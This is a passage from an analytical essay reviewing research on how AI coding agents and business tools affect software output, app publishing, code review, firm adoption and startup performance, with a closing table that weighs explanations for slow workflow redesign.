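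| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

Adding the columns gives the headline results of about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Agents that work alone can't publish releases, so they raise only the commit total. Without them, the increase in commits is about 145%, still much larger than the 30% increase in releases.

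Developers may adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make almost any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run on different computers, had a lasting effect of about 23%, compared with 109% for agents working alongside a developer. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the gain in commits with these agents.

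The figure for releases is harder to interpret because a release may contain one small fix or several months of work. The data also exclude private projects, such as a program a repair firm writes for its own dispatcher.

App store data show whether more software reaches customers. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not increase in any store where researchers could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

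Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users. The flat total is stronger evidence for this than the falling share of apps that find an audience, because the number that find one can rise even as the share falls. For example, if new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Publishing an app is a small form of business creation, and AI seems to have made publishing much easier without a matching increase in customers.

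The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. Researchers could compare new apps whose developers used AI heavily with new apps whose developers did not. If both kinds lost users equally, people's limited time would be the better explanation.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

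Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The gain was only about 12% at adoption and grew with use. Other methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of adoption, one of them about 14%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

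The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Longer working time accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

The company's reviewers couldn't keep up. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Fewer of the human reviews included a comment. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

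The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Other damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair, might take longer to appear.

This is workflow redesign, because the company changed who checks its code and sometimes skipped the human check. Faster coding put pressure on the company to reorganise, but He and colleagues do not report that an AI system proposed the new arrangement. The redesign was also unusually easy, since AI reviewers could join a process already done on computers.

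### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Narayanan estimated in AI as Normal Technology that coding is a third of software work. If so, making coding ten times faster cuts the total time by 30%, so the same people can finish about 1.4 times as many projects.

The calculation assumes that people can spend the time they save on the rest of the work. If different people write and review the code, the gain may be smaller. Suppose a firm's programmers can write ten changes a week and its reviewers can check twelve. If AI lets the programmers write a hundred, the firm can ship only twelve, 20% more than before, unless it adds reviewers or changes how it reviews.

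Demirer and colleagues use a model with several stages, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If y is a stage's output, x is what arrives from the stage before and e is human effort, all relative to their levels before AI, their best estimate is

y = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25 × e⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents mean that more code is a poor substitute for human effort. If e stays at 1, even unlimited code raises the next stage's output by only 59%.

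Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their earlier level. Putting x = 3.28 into the formula gives a 54% increase in the number of files changed, and using each result as the next x gives increases of 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured increases, in the same order, were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The fit is close, but Demirer and colleagues chose the model's two parameters to match these five numbers, so it is weak evidence that the model is right.

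When the model assumes that agents, the newer tools, only write code faster, it underestimates their effect on commits and pull requests. Agents therefore seem to help with later stages too, and the bottleneck may move again as they improve. But a bottleneck would slow a firm in the same way whether the remaining work needed a special kind of intelligence or only a person's approval.

### Adding AI to existing work

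*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers in 66 firms. A randomly chosen group of workers received an AI tool inside the applications they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours.

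Random selection makes this good evidence about the tool's effect on individuals. This evidence can't show what a firm would gain by reorganising, because a worker who writes emails faster can't cancel a meeting that colleagues still expect to attend. The equivalent at the repair firm would be helping the dispatcher write messages while technicians still made two visits.

Official surveys suggest that most American firms have made little progress with either approach. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a representative US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. So only about 8% of all firms used it in more than three of the 15 functions the survey covered. Large firms were more likely to use AI, so the firms that used it employed 32%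 of workers.

*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the survey also asks about changes to workflows. In an earlier survey summarised by the Census Bureau, many firms that used AI had trained staff and developed new workflows, and few had reduced employment because of AI. Firms that used AI also performed better than others, but this doesn't show that AI or the new workflows improved their performance, because well-run firms may adopt new technology sooner. A new workflow could be as minor as having someone check an AI-written email before sending it.

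Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and more than half said their firms had invested in AI. Their later column, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describes adoption as widespread but shallow and reports that measured productivity gains are smaller than executives perceive. In another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90% of firms reported that AI had no measurable effect on employment (People Matters, *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*, 2026). A firm could still have reorganised its work without changing how many people it employs.

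One possible source of larger gains is the knowledge a firm builds up about its own work. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, attribute productivity gains from AI investment to such knowledge, which workers acquire by doing the job. They measure this knowledge indirectly, from workers' job descriptions. If they are right, two firms could buy the same coding agent and get very different results because only one has workers who know details such as which supplier closes early on Fridays and give them to the agent.

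### Reorganised firms and new ones

Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within workflows designed before it existed. They expect much larger gains when firms rebuild those workflows, as happened when factories reorganised around electricity. They name four obstacles: firms don't trust agents with important decisions, their data are hard for machines to use, their systems are designed for people to read screens and fill in forms, and managers find it safer to improve an existing process than to replace it.

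Rothschild and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is not the capability of the models, but they don't measure this, and they work for a company that sells AI. Their best example is software development, where reorganisation has started early. Software is the work that models do best, but its records are also the easiest for machines to read, so either could explain the early start.

They also think that established firms have the resources to rebuild but little incentive to disrupt themselves, while new firms have the incentive but lack the resources. They expect a new competitor to eventually force the others to follow.

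Bank tellers illustrate how this could happen. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes how cash machines took over much of a teller's work from the 1970s. The average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more time selling services. The total number of tellers did not begin a long decline until after 2010. The United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022.

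Oks attributes the decline to smartphones. A cash machine did part of a teller's job inside a branch, while a banking app removed most reasons to visit one. Some new competitors, such as Revolut, never needed branches. Oks concludes that a technology has its greatest effect when people create a new way of working based on it, instead of using it for some of the tasks in the old one.

If this also applies to AI, surveys of existing firms could miss the most important changes. A new repair firm could require a photograph with every booking and hire technicians on terms that suit its schedule, without having to persuade anybody to give up an old arrangement. It can therefore be easier to introduce a new workflow by starting a business than by reorganizing an existing one, though the new firm still has to find customers.

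Oks's example does not show that new firms must lead reorganisation. Bank of America, which is far older than the smartphone, closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. It had a strong incentive to reorganise because its customers had stopped coming to the branches. The repair firm might likewise change its workflow if its customers moved to a competitor that fixes appliances in one visit.

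### Experiments with founders

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an early trial with Kenyan business owners. Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen owners access to an AI assistant that advised them on running their businesses. The assistant ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers found no statistically significant average effect on revenue and profit.

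That result is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable. The trial also tested advice rather than action. An owner had to ask a useful question, judge the answer and act on it, and a failure at any of these steps could keep good advice from helping. Still, the trial shows that a model can answer business questions fluently without improving the business.

A more recent experiment, Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), studied how founders of 515 fast-growing startups use AI throughout a firm. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, all the firms received technical training, access to leading models and credits to pay for using them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of other firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the remaining founders attended workshops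 on general business practice.

The founders who studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, especially in product development and strategy. Their firms completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for workers did not change.

One startup that provides services at customers' premises rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a series of AI modules. This case is closer to the repair firm's problem than any benchmark task is. It shows that people can use existing AI to redesign such work, but we can't tell from one selected success how often such attempts would work.

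The average increase in revenue could also be misleading, because Kim and colleagues found the largest gains among firms at or above the 90th percentile. In an invented example, 90 of 100 firms in each group earn $1,000. The other ten earn $20,000 each in the comparison group and $46,100 each in the group that studied the cases. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high in the second group, even though nine firms in ten gained nothing.

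Kim and colleagues planned to vary both founders' knowledge of AI and the encouragement they received to use it, according to *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, their September 2025 registration of the trial. The encouragement may therefore account for some of the effect. The registration describes an eight-week course and the Harvard account a ten-week one, but either is too short to show whether the firms would survive.

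Still, this is the strongest evidence here that redesign can improve a firm's results. The groups were selected at random, so the difference between them was not simply due to better founders choosing to reorganise. Both groups had the same models, so the difference came from finding where to use them.

It also raises a problem for the claim that a good coding model can already redesign work. Founders in the comparison group could have asked a leading model how to reorganise their firms. If they did, its answers were less useful than a set of cases. If they didn't, the model may have had the ability, but the founders may not have thought to ask. A third group of founders, who received no cases but had to ask a model for a complete redesign, would help separate these explanations.

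Statistics on new companies would be useful if they recorded more than registrations, since someone can register a firm and never sell anything. It would be more informative to know how many new firms have customers after a year or two, and how many of their founders work alone. A rise in surviving one-person firms, especially in fields where founders used to hire programmers, would suggest that coding agents had removed a real obstacle, but it would not show that an agent could replace the founder.

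### Several explanations for slow change

In all these data, people decide how to use AI, so the results can overstate or understate what a model can do. A founder may supply judgement that the model lacks, and the firm's success then makes the model look more capable than it is. The model may look less capable than it is if the founder takes a week to approve a change it proposed in a minute, or never asks it about the firm's biggest problem.

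Differences in AI use between similar workers suggest that the models' ability isn't the only limit on adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half do. Workers doing much the same job presumably need much the same ability from a model, so their employers' rules, their access to tools and their own habits could explain why only some use it. The finding covers only whether people use AI at all, so it doesn't show that the models could redesign the job.

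Even the most common reason firms gave in the earlier Census survey for not using AI, that it does not apply to their business, is ambiguous. The owner of a repair firm may say this because a model can't replace a compressor, or because nobody has shown the owner that AI could use photographs to prevent second visits.

The slow spread of workflow redesign and the lack of customers for new apps could have at least five causes, which call for different observations:

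| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | Agents fail to redesign firms or win customers where people new to the job succeed with the same information, money and authority |
| Law | Agents take on more work where a government lets them sign contracts or open accounts, but not in similar places that forbid it |
| Lack of trust | Firms give the same agents more authority once an insurer agrees to pay for their mistakes |
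| Lack of data | The same agent does much better in firms that keep complete records than in similar firms that do not |
| Lack of demand | Experienced human founders with enough money also fail to find customers for similar products |

These causes can also combine. An insurer may refuse to cover an agent because it makes too many mistakes, so the lack of trust comes partly from a lack of ability. Researchers would learn most by removing the obstacles other than ability one at a time. At the repair firm, they could first give the agent the parts records, then the authority to change the schedule, and then insurance against a bad week. If second visits fell after the first step, the agent had lacked data. If they never fell, but a human consultant with the same records and authority could reduce them, it would be more likely that the agent lacked an ability.

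The data may also be too early to show the effects of recent models. The Census survey covered a period that ended in January 2026, and the software company's records end in April. If the length of software task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it has doubled about three times since January. A company that began reorganising around the models of early 2026 may still be training its staff to use them.
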